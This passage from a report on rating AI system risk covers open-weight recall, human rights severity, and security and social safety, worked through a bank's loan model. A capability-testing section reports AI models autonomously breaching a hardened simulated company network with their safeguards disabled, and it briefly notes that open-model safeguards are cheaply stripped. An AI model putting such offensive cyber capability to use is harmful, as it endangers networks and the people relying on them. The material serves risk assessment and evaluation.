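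Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. People can then copy, alter and run the model on their own computers without any connection to the developer. Deleting the original leaves the copies intact, and a change to the licence affects only people who choose to obey it.

Recall, a standard remedy in product safety law, is unworkable once a developer has released a system's weights. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a recall as a measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Vietnam's draft of 10 October would have required developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system that threatened to cause harm. A developer that has released its weights can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot make them do so.

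Open models are also easier to misuse. People can cheaply remove their safeguards, and the developer can't detect or stop this. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can detect such attempts and withdraw access, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so releasing a model can create risks for products that don't use it.

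Because nobody can reverse the release of an open model, most of the useful checking has to happen beforehand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing how an open model would behave after someone deliberately retrained it to do harm. It also describes benefits of open models, including safety research and less concentrated power, and regards their wide spread as inevitable. The best open models are only several months behind the leading closed ones.

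Defenders of open release reply that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in 2024. On this view, if a search engine or an older open model already gives a fraudster the same help, one more model adds little risk, and restricting it would sacrifice its benefits while preventing almost no harm.

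This is a sound objection to counting every possible misuse of an open model as new harm. It is weaker when releases follow one another quickly, because people judge each release against existing tools that include the previous ones. If ten successive models each make a type of fraud 5% easier, no single release looks alarming, but together they make it 63% easier. Comparing every release to a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in a given year, would avoid this problem.

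Marginal risk also differs from capacity to spread. Marginal risk is how much harm a release adds, which an assessor can consider when rating effects on rights, security and social safety. Capacity to spread includes whether anyone could undo the release if that estimate turned out to be wrong. Being unable to recall an open model matters little if the model can do little harm, such as one that sorts holiday photographs.

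### Rating the loan system

The four points on the illustrative scale follow the reach of a fault rather than the number of people it has harmed so far.

| Rating | How far harm can spread | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single case | A tool misreads one scanned payslip |
| 2 | Repeated within one organisation | A bank's own formula undervalues seasonal income at every branch |
| 3 | Shared across organisations | Several lenders rely on the same model |
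| 4 | Self-continuing or impossible to recall | A provider publishes its lending system for anyone to download |

The loan system rates 3 for spread because two other lenders use the same underlying model. If each is as large as the bank, a fault in the model could affect 1.2 million applications a year instead of 400,000. The scale rating stays at 2 because it covers only the bank's own deployment. Adding the other lenders' applicants to it would count the same danger twice.

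The system rates below 4 because the bank can switch it off and reopen the decisions. It would rate below 4 even if the model's developer had published the weights, because the rating applies to the system the bank runs. The rating would rise to 4 if the software company released the whole lending system to the public.

Switching to another developer's model may not be enough to lower the rating to 2. It would remove the obvious link to the other two lenders, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that many errors could still coincide. The bank should keep the rating at 3 until a test on shared applications shows little overlap in errors.

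A rating of 3 can mean three lenders or three hundred, so the assessor should record the number of organisations beside it. That number may be hard to find because the bank knows its supplier and the supplier knows its own customers, but perhaps only the model's developer knows who else has built on the model. Vietnam's classification dossier, as Tilleke & Gibbins describe it, does not require this number.

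## Rating effects on human rights

The fourth factor is how badly a system harms each affected person's rights. If two systems each make 1,000 mistakes a year, one that wrongly cancels residence permits does more harm than one that sends people the wrong parking fine.

Human rights are basic entitlements, such as privacy, a fair trial and equal treatment, that treaties and constitutions guarantee to everyone. EU law calls them fundamental rights. Vietnam's AI law makes impact on human rights a criterion for classifying AI systems but gives no method for judging it. An assessor can at least take a list of rights from the 2013 Constitution and the two main UN human rights covenants, which Vietnam joined in 1982.

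### From affected groups to particular rights

The assessor first divides the affected people into groups that the system could treat differently. For the loan system, these might include salaried employees, market traders with irregular incomes and people in poor neighbourhoods. The assessor then names the rights at stake for each group and describes how the system could interfere with those rights. A specific description is much more useful than the single word "discrimination" because the bank can test it.

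| Right | How the loan system could interfere with it |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | It undervalues irregular income, or treats a poor neighbourhood as a sign of default |
| Privacy | It collects more details of people's spending than a lending decision needs |
| Effective remedy | The refusal letter gives no reasons, so the applicant has nothing to contest |
| Adequate standard of living | A family that needs money urgently has to borrow at a ruinous rate |

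Nobody has a human right to a loan, and a bank may refuse people who are unlikely to repay. The assessor therefore counts only those refusals that treat people unequally or leave them without recourse. The assessor also considers approved applicants, since the bank may have misused their data.

### How the UN Guiding Principles define severity

Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, the severity of an impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects. Irremediable character means how hard it is to restore those people to their previous position or an equivalent one. The wording can confuse readers of AI laws, where "scale" usually means the number of people affected.

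An impact can be severe on any one of these grounds. A wrongful deportation, for example, is severe even though it affects only one person. The rights rating depends only on how grave the harm is and how hard it is to repair, because the scale rating already covers the number of people affected.

Harm is often harder to repair the longer it goes uncorrected. If a bank corrects a wrongful loan refusal the next day, the applicant has lost very little. If the correction takes six months, the applicant may have given up the market stall that the loan was meant to pay for, and an approval would not bring it back. Assessors can test how repairable a harm is by asking what the person would still be missing after the organisation had fully corrected its mistake.

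The assessor also estimates how likely each impact is. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreparable if it waited, rather than simply rank them by severity times likelihood. Suppose one harm has a severity of 1 and a probability of 1 in 100, and another has a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000. Multiplication gives both a risk of 0.01, but under the Guiding Principles the company should deal with the more severe harm first.

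### Consulting people and checking remedies

People with direct experience of a situation can point out harms that the bank's engineers would miss. Market traders might explain that they earn much of their yearly income in the weeks before the Lunar New Year, so a model based on the last three months would misjudge them for most of the year. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) recommends including people who are at disproportionate risk, especially vulnerable or least able to influence the system's design. It also recommends that assessors consider how their own background limits what they notice.

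The last step is to check remedies. An applicant needs to know that a system made the decision and why, and to be able to reach someone who can change it in time to help. EU data protection law gives people the right to contest many fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection can cover a credit score itself if the lender relies heavily on it. An assessor can test a remedy by submitting a few trial appeals and timing the replies.

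HUDERIA ranks responses to a harm in order of preference: avoiding it, reducing it, restoring the people affected to their earlier situation and, if nothing else works, compensating them.

### HUDERIA, Article 27 and the Catalan template

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. It approved the HUDERIA methodology in February 2025 and a set of supporting checklists in February 2026. Companies and public bodies may use all or part of it, but nobody has to. The method has four elements:

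- an analysis of the system's context, which identifies possible harms and filters out systems that pose little risk;
- consultation with the people affected;
- a detailed assessment of each harm's gravity, scope, reversibility and probability;
- a plan for reducing the harms and providing remedies.

The context analysis includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all, such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better. HUDERIA doesn't prescribe a way to combine its four measures into a risk level, but it advises that any method should take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. This flexibility makes it usable in very different countries, but two organisations could follow it faithfully and assign different levels to the same system.

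Article 27 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank in the EU would therefore have to complete an assessment before first using the loan system. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must also report the results to the authorities.

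The article doesn't explain how to rate any of these risks. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, told the Catalan Data Protection Authority that he had helped draft a much broader provision, which was "somewhat watered down" in political negotiations.

Mantelero then led a project for the authority to develop a method that deployers could use. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA*, rate every affected right separately, with four levels from low to very high:

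1. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how much of the identified group it could reach.
2. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. Effort is low if someone only has to spend time correcting a record, and very high if the person can never recover.
3. A grid combines likelihood and severity into one risk level for that right.
4. The assessor chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates what remains.

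The template has four levels, like the scale used here, and is designed to give no overall score. If a system has a small effect on data protection and a large effect on free expression, rating its overall effect on rights as medium would understate the harm to people whose speech the system suppresses.

| | HUDERIA | EU AI Act, Article 27 | Catalan template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding on some deployers | Voluntary |
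| Severity | Gravity, scope, reversibility | No measure | Gravity, effort to overcome |
| Likelihood | Probability | No measure | Probability, exposure |
| Result | Format left to the user | A written description | One level for each right |
| Consultation | A separate element, adapted to the risk | Not required by the article | Questions in the planning stage |

The Catalan template is the most useful of the three for rating, but HUDERIA is better for finding harms. The Article 27 assessment applies only to systems the law has already classed as high-risk, so it doesn't determine the risk level. The deployer carries out that assessment, whereas in Vietnam the provider classifies the system and may know less about the people affected.

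Exposure depends on which group the assessor chooses. A bank that assessed the loan system's applicants only as a whole could report low exposure and miss the market traders, who most need protection.

### What the pilots found

According to the Catalan Data Protection Authority, the Catalan project tried the template on four real cases: a system that assessed students and predicted dropout, a tool for managing staff, a system that used medical images to guide cancer treatment, and a voice assistant for elderly people.

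Two of the cases had problems that an ordinary accuracy test could have missed. The cancer system had used data only from white patients, and the assessment led its developers to extend the study to other continents, as the Barcelona newspaper ARA reported in *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights* (2025). A test on other white patients might have shown excellent results. The student system used traffic-light colours to mark students who needed help, but the colours discouraged both the students and their teachers. Even an accurate red light could make a student more likely to give up.

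People with suitable training could complete a first round of assessment in two or three meetings of three hours each. That is encouraging for organisations that fear a heavy administrative burden, but the participants had advantages that most banks will not have. They were mostly data protection officers, and they discussed each case with a specialist in the method and with experts from the other organisations. The four rounds of discussion did not include the patients or students. Mantelero accepts that the result will always depend on the assessor's skill and judgement.

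Elsewhere, many professionals are less sure how to assess effects on human rights. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), several complained about a lack of guidance on fundamental rights. One said that measuring these risks was "certainly even more difficult than for data protection", and another worried about intruding on other teams' work. A bank may therefore need to decide who is responsible for the assessment before it chooses a template.

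Civil society groups worry that organisations will make the assessment too easy. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), calls for funding for public participation and for ways to challenge the results. Proper consultation would take longer than nine hours. A reasonable compromise is to use the short version to find the serious risks, then spend the consultation budget on those.

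### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that a system can do serious harm even when many of its predictions are correct. The tax administration, which paid parents a childcare allowance, used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer checks. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax administration still held dual-nationality records for about 1.4 million people, which it did not need to assess benefits. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million.

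A check could ruin a family financially. Until 2019, the administration often reclaimed a whole year's allowance if parents could not account for a small part of their costs. A family that received €10,000 and lacked receipts for only €200 of the costs it had to prove could owe the full €10,000. If officials suspected fraud, they might also refuse a payment plan.

This case would count as a success in an accuracy figure, because the model flagged a file that did contain an error. If 700 of 1,000 flagged files contained errors, the model's flags would be right 70% of the time, whether the penalty was €200 or €10,000. The figure would also not show that nationality had influenced who came under suspicion. If officials check foreign nationals more often, they will find more errors among them, and training a model on those checks may reinforce the link it makes between nationality and errors.

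In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The basic compensation is €30,000, but money cannot restore a lost home or the years a family spent in debt.

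Some of the worst harms are hard to attribute. According to Statistics Netherlands, the authorities placed 1,115 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020. When the agency later compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely. Even without those cases, the effect on many families was grave and partly irreversible, which is a 4 on the rights scale. Most of that severity came from the repayment rule, so an assessor has to rate what the organisation does with a prediction as well as the prediction itself.

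### The objection to scoring rights

Some scholars object to trading rights against benefits, because rights exist largely to protect people from that kind of calculation. For example, a bank cannot justify discriminating against 3,000 market traders by showing that its system gives everyone else a faster answer.

Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights*, cite a version of this objection from the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who finds the EU Act's risk-based approach "difficult to reconcile with the safeguarding of fundamental rights". They themselves criticize the Act's fixed categories for omitting AI that helps to write laws. Governments already use software to group comments from public consultations, for example, and a poor grouping could make a minority opinion look like the majority's. This is a weakness of fixed lists rather than of rating, since an assessor could rate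 the harm to democratic participation directly.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that multiplying probability by impact puts very different experiences on a single scale, although some harms have no common measure. A regulator may have to compare biodiversity loss with poverty, for example. Fry argues that regulators then rely on their own sense of what matters, which depends on their circumstances, so the risk categories tend to reflect the interests of people with power. Fry cites an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of black women. People who have never faced such a stereotype may rate it as trivial.

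The usual reply is that courts already weigh interferences with rights. In a proportionality review, a judge asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden on the person is excessive compared with the benefit. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, expressed the last question as a formula. In its simplest form it is

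W = I ÷ J

where I is the intensity of the interference and J is the importance of the aim. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). If W is above 1, the interference is not justified. The full version also includes the general importance of each principle and the reliability of the evidence.

Suppose the bank uses applicants' neighbourhoods to predict default. If this interferes seriously with equal treatment and improves predictions moderately, W is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and the bank should stop. If applicants' own payment records predict default equally well, using neighbourhoods fails the necessity test and there is no need to calculate W. The formula makes a judge's reasoning easier to follow, but the judge still has to decide whether an interference is moderate or serious.

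Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's risk levels come from the same kind of balancing. For instance, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. They conclude that regulators can combine rights with measurement if they consider severity first. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a method or adjust a system's measurable features to get a lower classification.

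That warning points to a weakness in the comparison with courts. Unlike a judge, who is independent and hears from the person whose rights are at stake, a provider that classifies its own system may hear from nobody outside the company. Proportionality review shows that people can weigh rights in a disciplined way, but not that a provider will do so.

A middle position is to prohibit some interferences before any scoring begins. International law allows no exceptions to the bans on torture and slavery, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to respect the right's "essence". The bans in the EU and Vietnamese AI laws work similarly, and under HUDERIA the assessment ends if an organisation abandons a system as incompatible with human rights. For the remaining interferences, the Catalan template allows assessors to balance competing rights only after rating each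 one separately, so a benefit may justify an interference but cannot lower its rating.

This is the most defensible of the three positions. It uses scoring only to help an organisation decide which harms to deal with first, which scoring does reasonably well. The prohibitions still require judgement, as the exception for emotion recognition shows, but a legislature makes that judgement in public. A bank can take the same approach by ruling out any use of religion or ethnicity in lending, however much it might improve the predictions.

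### Rating the loan system

| Rating | Effect on rights | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | A letter misspells an applicant's name |
| 2 | Minor and quickly reversed | The system wrongly blocks an application, and an officer releases it the next day |
| 3 | Serious or hard to reverse | The system wrongly refuses people in one group far more often than others |
| 4 | Grave and irreversible | A false fraud alert leads the bank to seize and sell a family's home |

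A grave but fully repairable harm rates 3. A trivial harm rates 1 even if it is permanent, because otherwise losing a discount would count as a serious interference with rights.

The loan system rates 3. Its most serious effect is on equal treatment, because it wrongly refuses creditworthy market traders about 14 times as often as other creditworthy applicants. It also rates 3 for the right to an effective remedy if refused applicants receive no reasons and have no practical way to appeal. Its effects on privacy and living standards would probably rate 2 for most people. Its overall rating is the highest of these because a milder effect on one right does not offset a serious effect on another. It does not rate 4 because a refused personal loan does not usually cause grave and permanent harm.

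An applicant who appealed successfully would suffer only minor, quickly reversed harm if an officer who had not seen the score reviewed each appeal within two working days and could approve the loan. But many people never appeal, and those with the least time or confidence may be the least likely to. Suppose that 10% of wrongly refused traders appeal, compared with 30% of other wrongly refused applicants, and that officers correct 80% of the mistakes they review.

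| Group | Wrongly refused | Corrected on appeal | Still refused | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market traders | 3,000 | 240 | 2,760 | 13.8% |
| Everyone else | 3,000 | 720 | 2,280 | 0.8% |

The appeal would correct 960 mistakes, but traders would then be about 17 times as likely as others to remain wrongly refused. The rating for equal treatment should therefore stay at 3. To lower it to 2, the bank would have to show that it had closed this gap, either by correcting how the model treats irregular income or by having officers review every refused trader's application without waiting for an appeal.

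## Rating effects on security and social safety

Security and social safety, the fifth and sixth factors, concern things that many people share, such as a power supply, a computer network or a peaceful street. A wrongful loan refusal harms one applicant, and the rights rating covers it. But if an AI system that dispatches ambulances fails, everyone in the city is less safe.

Security and social safety use the same four-point scale but get separate ratings, because a system can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, a tool that finds software flaws may have a large effect on security but little effect on the daily running of a city.

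### Five terms that laws run together

| Term | What it protects | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | People's lives, bodies and property | A delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian |
| Cybersecurity | Computer systems, their data and the people who depend on them | An intruder alters a hospital's records |
| National security | A state's existence, territory and independence | A foreign agency steals air defence plans |
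| Public order | People's ability to live together without violence | A faked recording sets off a riot |
| Social safety | The orderly and secure running of everyday life | A city has no running water for a week |

One event can affect both security and social safety. An intruder who shuts down a power station has breached its cybersecurity, and a long blackout also stops hospitals and water pumps. For rating purposes, security covers cybersecurity and national security, while social safety covers public order and physical dangers to the public. An injury to a single pedestrian already counts as an effect on that person's rights.

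Legal definitions of national security vary in breadth. Legal experts drew up the Siracusa Principles in 1984 to interpret the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The Principles limit national security to protecting a nation's existence, territory or independence against force or the threat of force. Under them, a government cannot invoke national security against a merely local disturbance. Vietnam's 2004 Law on National Security uses a broader definition that includes the stability and sustainable development of the socialist system.

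The meaning of "cybersecurity" also varies between laws. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines it as the activities needed to protect networks, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. Vietnam's 2018 Law on Cybersecurity defined it as ensuring that online activity does not harm national security, social order and safety, or anyone's lawful rights. Under Vietnam's definition, an online rumour could be a cybersecurity matter even if nobody had broken into a computer.

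### Social safety in Vietnamese and EU law

Vietnam's AI law uses the term "social safety" in Article 7, which bans some falsified content. In VGP's English text, the ban applies if the content threatens serious harm to "national security, public order, or social safety", which makes public order and social safety look like separate tests. The National Assembly's original text has a single set phrase, *trật tự, an toàn xã hội*, or "social order and safety". Article 6 uses the same phrase to identify essential sectors that need stricter risk management.

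Other articles of the law use different terms. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an event that causes or risks "significant harm to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order, the environment", or that disrupts information systems critical to national security. Article 12 makes everyone from developers to users responsible for dealing with incidents that could harm "social order". The law defines none of these terms, so a provider cannot tell whether their meanings differ.

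EU law has no exact equivalent of the Vietnamese phrase "social safety". The nearest concepts are probably "public policy" and "public security", which member states may cite to restrict people's free movement. In Bouchereau (1977), the EU's Court of Justice held that public policy requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, beyond the disturbance that any breach of the law involves. In Tsakouridis (2010), it accepted that a threat to essential public services may affect public security. Both concepts overlap with social safety, but the court has set a threshold for them that the Vietnamese phrase lacks.

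The closest match to security and social safety in the EU AI Act is the high-risk list's entry on safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This entry protects services rather than public order, so it would not cover a program that produced a faked recording that led to a riot.

### Questions an assessor can answer

An assessor can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking about consequences that people can observe.

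| Question | Where to look | What raises the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Which essential service fails if the system fails? | A list of services that depend on it | Emergency care, power, water or payments |
| For how long? | Past outages and recovery drills | An outage longer than people can safely wait |
| Can staff take over by hand? | A drill with the system switched off | Too few trained staff |
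| What would an attacker gain by misusing it? | Permissions, stored data, connected equipment | Control of machinery, money or other networks |
| Would public services stop? | Contracts with public bodies | Courts, schools or benefit offices with no substitute |

The assessor should compare the likely length of an outage with the time people can safely do without the service. A tax office can lose its website for two days without much harm, but people may die if an emergency telephone line fails for 20 minutes.

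Manual fallbacks are easy to overestimate. A control room that has relied on an AI system for five years may still have the old manuals but nobody who has followed them. A drill shows how much of the normal service the staff can actually provide, and a simple formula turns the result into an estimate of the loss:

L = N × T × (1 − f)

Here N is the number of people who depend on the service, T is the length of the outage in hours, and f is the share of the service that the fallback maintains. If a water company's control system serving 200,000 people fails for six hours, and staff can keep 75% of the supply running by hand, the loss is 300,000 person-hours. With no fallback, it is 1.2 million. The total should not replace the separate figures for people and hours, because 1,000 people without water for 50 days also lose 1.2 million person-hours but are in far more danger.

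The question about attackers is partly economic. An attack pays if

p × G > C

where p is its chance of success, G is the attacker's gain and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds. At a cost of $20,000 per attempt, only targets worth more than $200,000 are attractive. If AI cuts the cost to $200, a target worth $2,000 is enough, which could include a village clinic.

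In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had found that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. An assessor should therefore check ordinary precautions, such as prompt software updates, before considering more unusual threats.

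### Serious incidents as severity anchors

Legal definitions of a serious incident can serve as fixed points on the scale. They describe events that have already happened, but an assessor can ask whether a system's worst plausible failure would meet them. The table compares Article 19 of Vietnam's Decree 142, as summarised by Viet An Law, with Article 3 of the EU AI Act.

| Harm to | Decree 142 | EU AI Act |
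|---|---|---|
| People | Death or severe harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Property | Significant damage, or severe disruption of an organisation | Serious harm |
| Rights | Serious infringement of rights or lawful interests | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| Services | Severe disruption of public or essential services | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
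| State and public order | Impact on national security or on social order and safety | Not listed |
| Environment | Not listed | Serious harm |

The EU sets a high bar for disruptions to services by requiring them to be irreversible. A two-day power cut might not qualify, since the power comes back, although any deaths it caused would count separately. The decree's wording is more useful for rating because it requires only that the disruption be severe.

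The decree apparently sets no minimum severity for an "impact" on social order and safety, although its other criteria include words such as "severe", "serious" or "significant". Read literally, it could count a chatbot sending a few dozen people to the wrong street festival as a serious incident. An assessor can reasonably apply the threshold for services here too.

Another difference is that the law includes events that only risk significant harm, while the decree, according to Viet An Law's summary, requires an actual consequence. A rating made before launch has to follow the law's approach because no consequence has occurred yet.

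Incident reports can later show whether a rating was right. A company must confirm an incident as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation. It must then report the results of its repairs within 15 days of its preliminary report. By default, reporting an incident is not an admission of fault, so companies have one less reason to stay silent.

### Testing what a model could do

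Capability testing rates what a model could do, whereas the questions so far start from a system's declared use. Testers give the model a dangerous task in a closed environment and record whether it succeeds. This can reveal that a model sold as a coding assistant can also break into networks.

One such environment is a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can run attacks without harming anyone. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

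The range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The models received a goal and worked without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
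|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at such a low price.

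The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, most of which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions will do.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- It was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
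- Its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The models could have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person guiding them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

OpenAI uses capability tests to set its own risk levels. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that its own results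 support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

Zero Energy mainly tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack given a broad goal. The security company Irregular has tested whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite. The evidence for a Critical rating is therefore stronger for complete attacks than for breaking into the best-protected real systems.

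A risk level applies to a whole system, so a model's Critical test result is not enough to determine the security rating. An attacker gains little from a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra that has no network access and takes no outside instructions, but much more from an agent that follows strangers' instructions and can reach other computers. An assessor can use the test result to judge how much depends on those restrictions and on the model's safeguards.

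Progress in the most advanced AI models affects even systems that contain no advanced AI, since attackers can use these models against them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that this progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A hospital that rated an attack on its appointment system as unlikely in 2025 should review that rating.

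### Defence exclusions and export controls

Some of the systems that matter most for national security never receive a risk level because the law excludes them. Vietnam's law leaves out purely defence, security and cipher work. The EU AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The EU treats ordinary policing as separate from national security, so its AI Act covers police use of AI and classifies several such uses as high-risk. The exclusion in Vietnam's AI law refers to "security" (*an ninh*), while other articles of the same law refer to "national security" (*an ninh quốc gia*). The shorter term could include ordinary police work, but the law leaves this unclear.

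The EU and Vietnamese exclusions are both limited by the word "only" or "exclusively". If a city borrows an army's image-recognition system to direct traffic, even temporarily, the EU Act applies to it. Vietnam's wording should lead to the same result.

Vietnam also has special rules for sensitive systems that its law covers. According to Viet An Law, systems for the internal work of Party, political, defence and security agencies need not appear on the public AI portal. VCI Legal says the Ministry of Public Security decides on companies' applications to test systems that handle state secrets or connect directly to information infrastructure important to national security. The public is therefore least able to check the ratings of systems that may affect security the most.

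Governments can also act on security grounds without using risk levels. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An executive order issued that June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

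Export controls apply to the model regardless of how each customer uses it, so a customer who used one of the two models to correct grammar lost access to it along with everyone else. After this episode, assessors have another kind of failure to consider. A service that depended entirely on one of these models would have needed a fallback for 19 days, much longer than most outages that companies plan for.

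### The dispute over broad terms

Supporters of broad terms such as "social safety" value them because they cover harms that the drafters did not foresee, which is also why others prefer factors to fixed lists. A law written in 2015 would probably not have mentioned telephone fraud with a cloned voice, but a broad term would let an authority act when such calls first appeared.

The terms "security" and "social safety" are broad enough that they can also be applied to lawful speech and dissent. Suppose residents use an AI tool to translate and map complaints about a factory that pollutes a river, and 5,000 of them then gather peacefully outside its gates. The tool rates 1 because no essential service has failed and nobody is in danger, even though an official could describe it as a threat to social order. A false flood warning that sends 5,000 people rushing onto a narrow bridge rates 3.

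In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee criticised Vietnam for vague and broadly worded offences that restrict free expression. The phrase "social order and safety" also appears in other Vietnamese rules that grant considerable powers. A cybersecurity decree in the official gazette, Công báo (2026), covers collecting electronic data about activities that infringe national security or social order and safety. The same provision covers suspending information systems and withdrawing domain names. An official finding that an AI tool threatens social order could therefore have consequences far beyond the tool's risk level.

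International human rights law allows governments to restrict speech to protect national security or public order, but the restriction must be necessary and the law precise enough for people to know what it forbids. Article 7 of Vietnam's AI law partly meets this standard because it applies only to falsified content that could cause serious harm. It would not cover the residents' accurate map. The decree's incident criterion has no such limits and is harder to defend.

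A workable compromise is to keep the broad term but require anyone who relies on it to name the service that would fail or the danger people would face, estimate how many people would be affected, and give evidence. An authority could do this within hours in a real emergency. Officials could still exaggerate a danger, so providers and users would still need a right to appeal to an independent court or regulator.

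### Rating the loan system

| Rating | Effect on security or social safety | Example in banking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No essential service or public danger | Decisions on personal loans stop for a day |
| 2 | Local and brief disruption | Cash machines in one district fail for an afternoon |
| 3 | Serious disruption or danger | A large bank's customers cannot make payments for several days |
| 4 | National or lasting damage | An attacker corrupts account records at most of the country's banks |

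A system should normally rate at least 3 if its worst plausible failure meets one of the serious-incident criteria for public services or public danger. It rates 4 if the damage would be national or lasting, for instance because a fault cascades from one network to others.

The loan system rates 1 for both security and social safety. If it failed for a week, about 7,700 applications would be late, and loan officers could handle the most urgent by hand. An intruder might steal applicants' financial details or approve fraudulent loans. The theft would be a serious breach of privacy, which is rated under human rights, and the fraud would cost the bank money, but neither would endanger the public or interrupt an essential service.

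Changes to the system's connections or role could raise either rating:

- If the bank let the system make transfers or connected it to the network that runs its cash machines, an intruder could use it to interrupt payments. Security would rise to 2 or 3, depending on how many customers lost access and for how long.
- If the government distributed emergency loans through the bank after a typhoon and the system were the only way to approve them, a failure could leave families without money for food or shelter. Social safety would rise to 3 unless staff had shown in a drill that they could take over.
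- If the bank replaced the scoring model with an agent that had GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities, open network access and weak safeguards, security would rise to at least 3, even if the agent's declared purpose were still to assess loans.

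## Combining the ratings into a risk level

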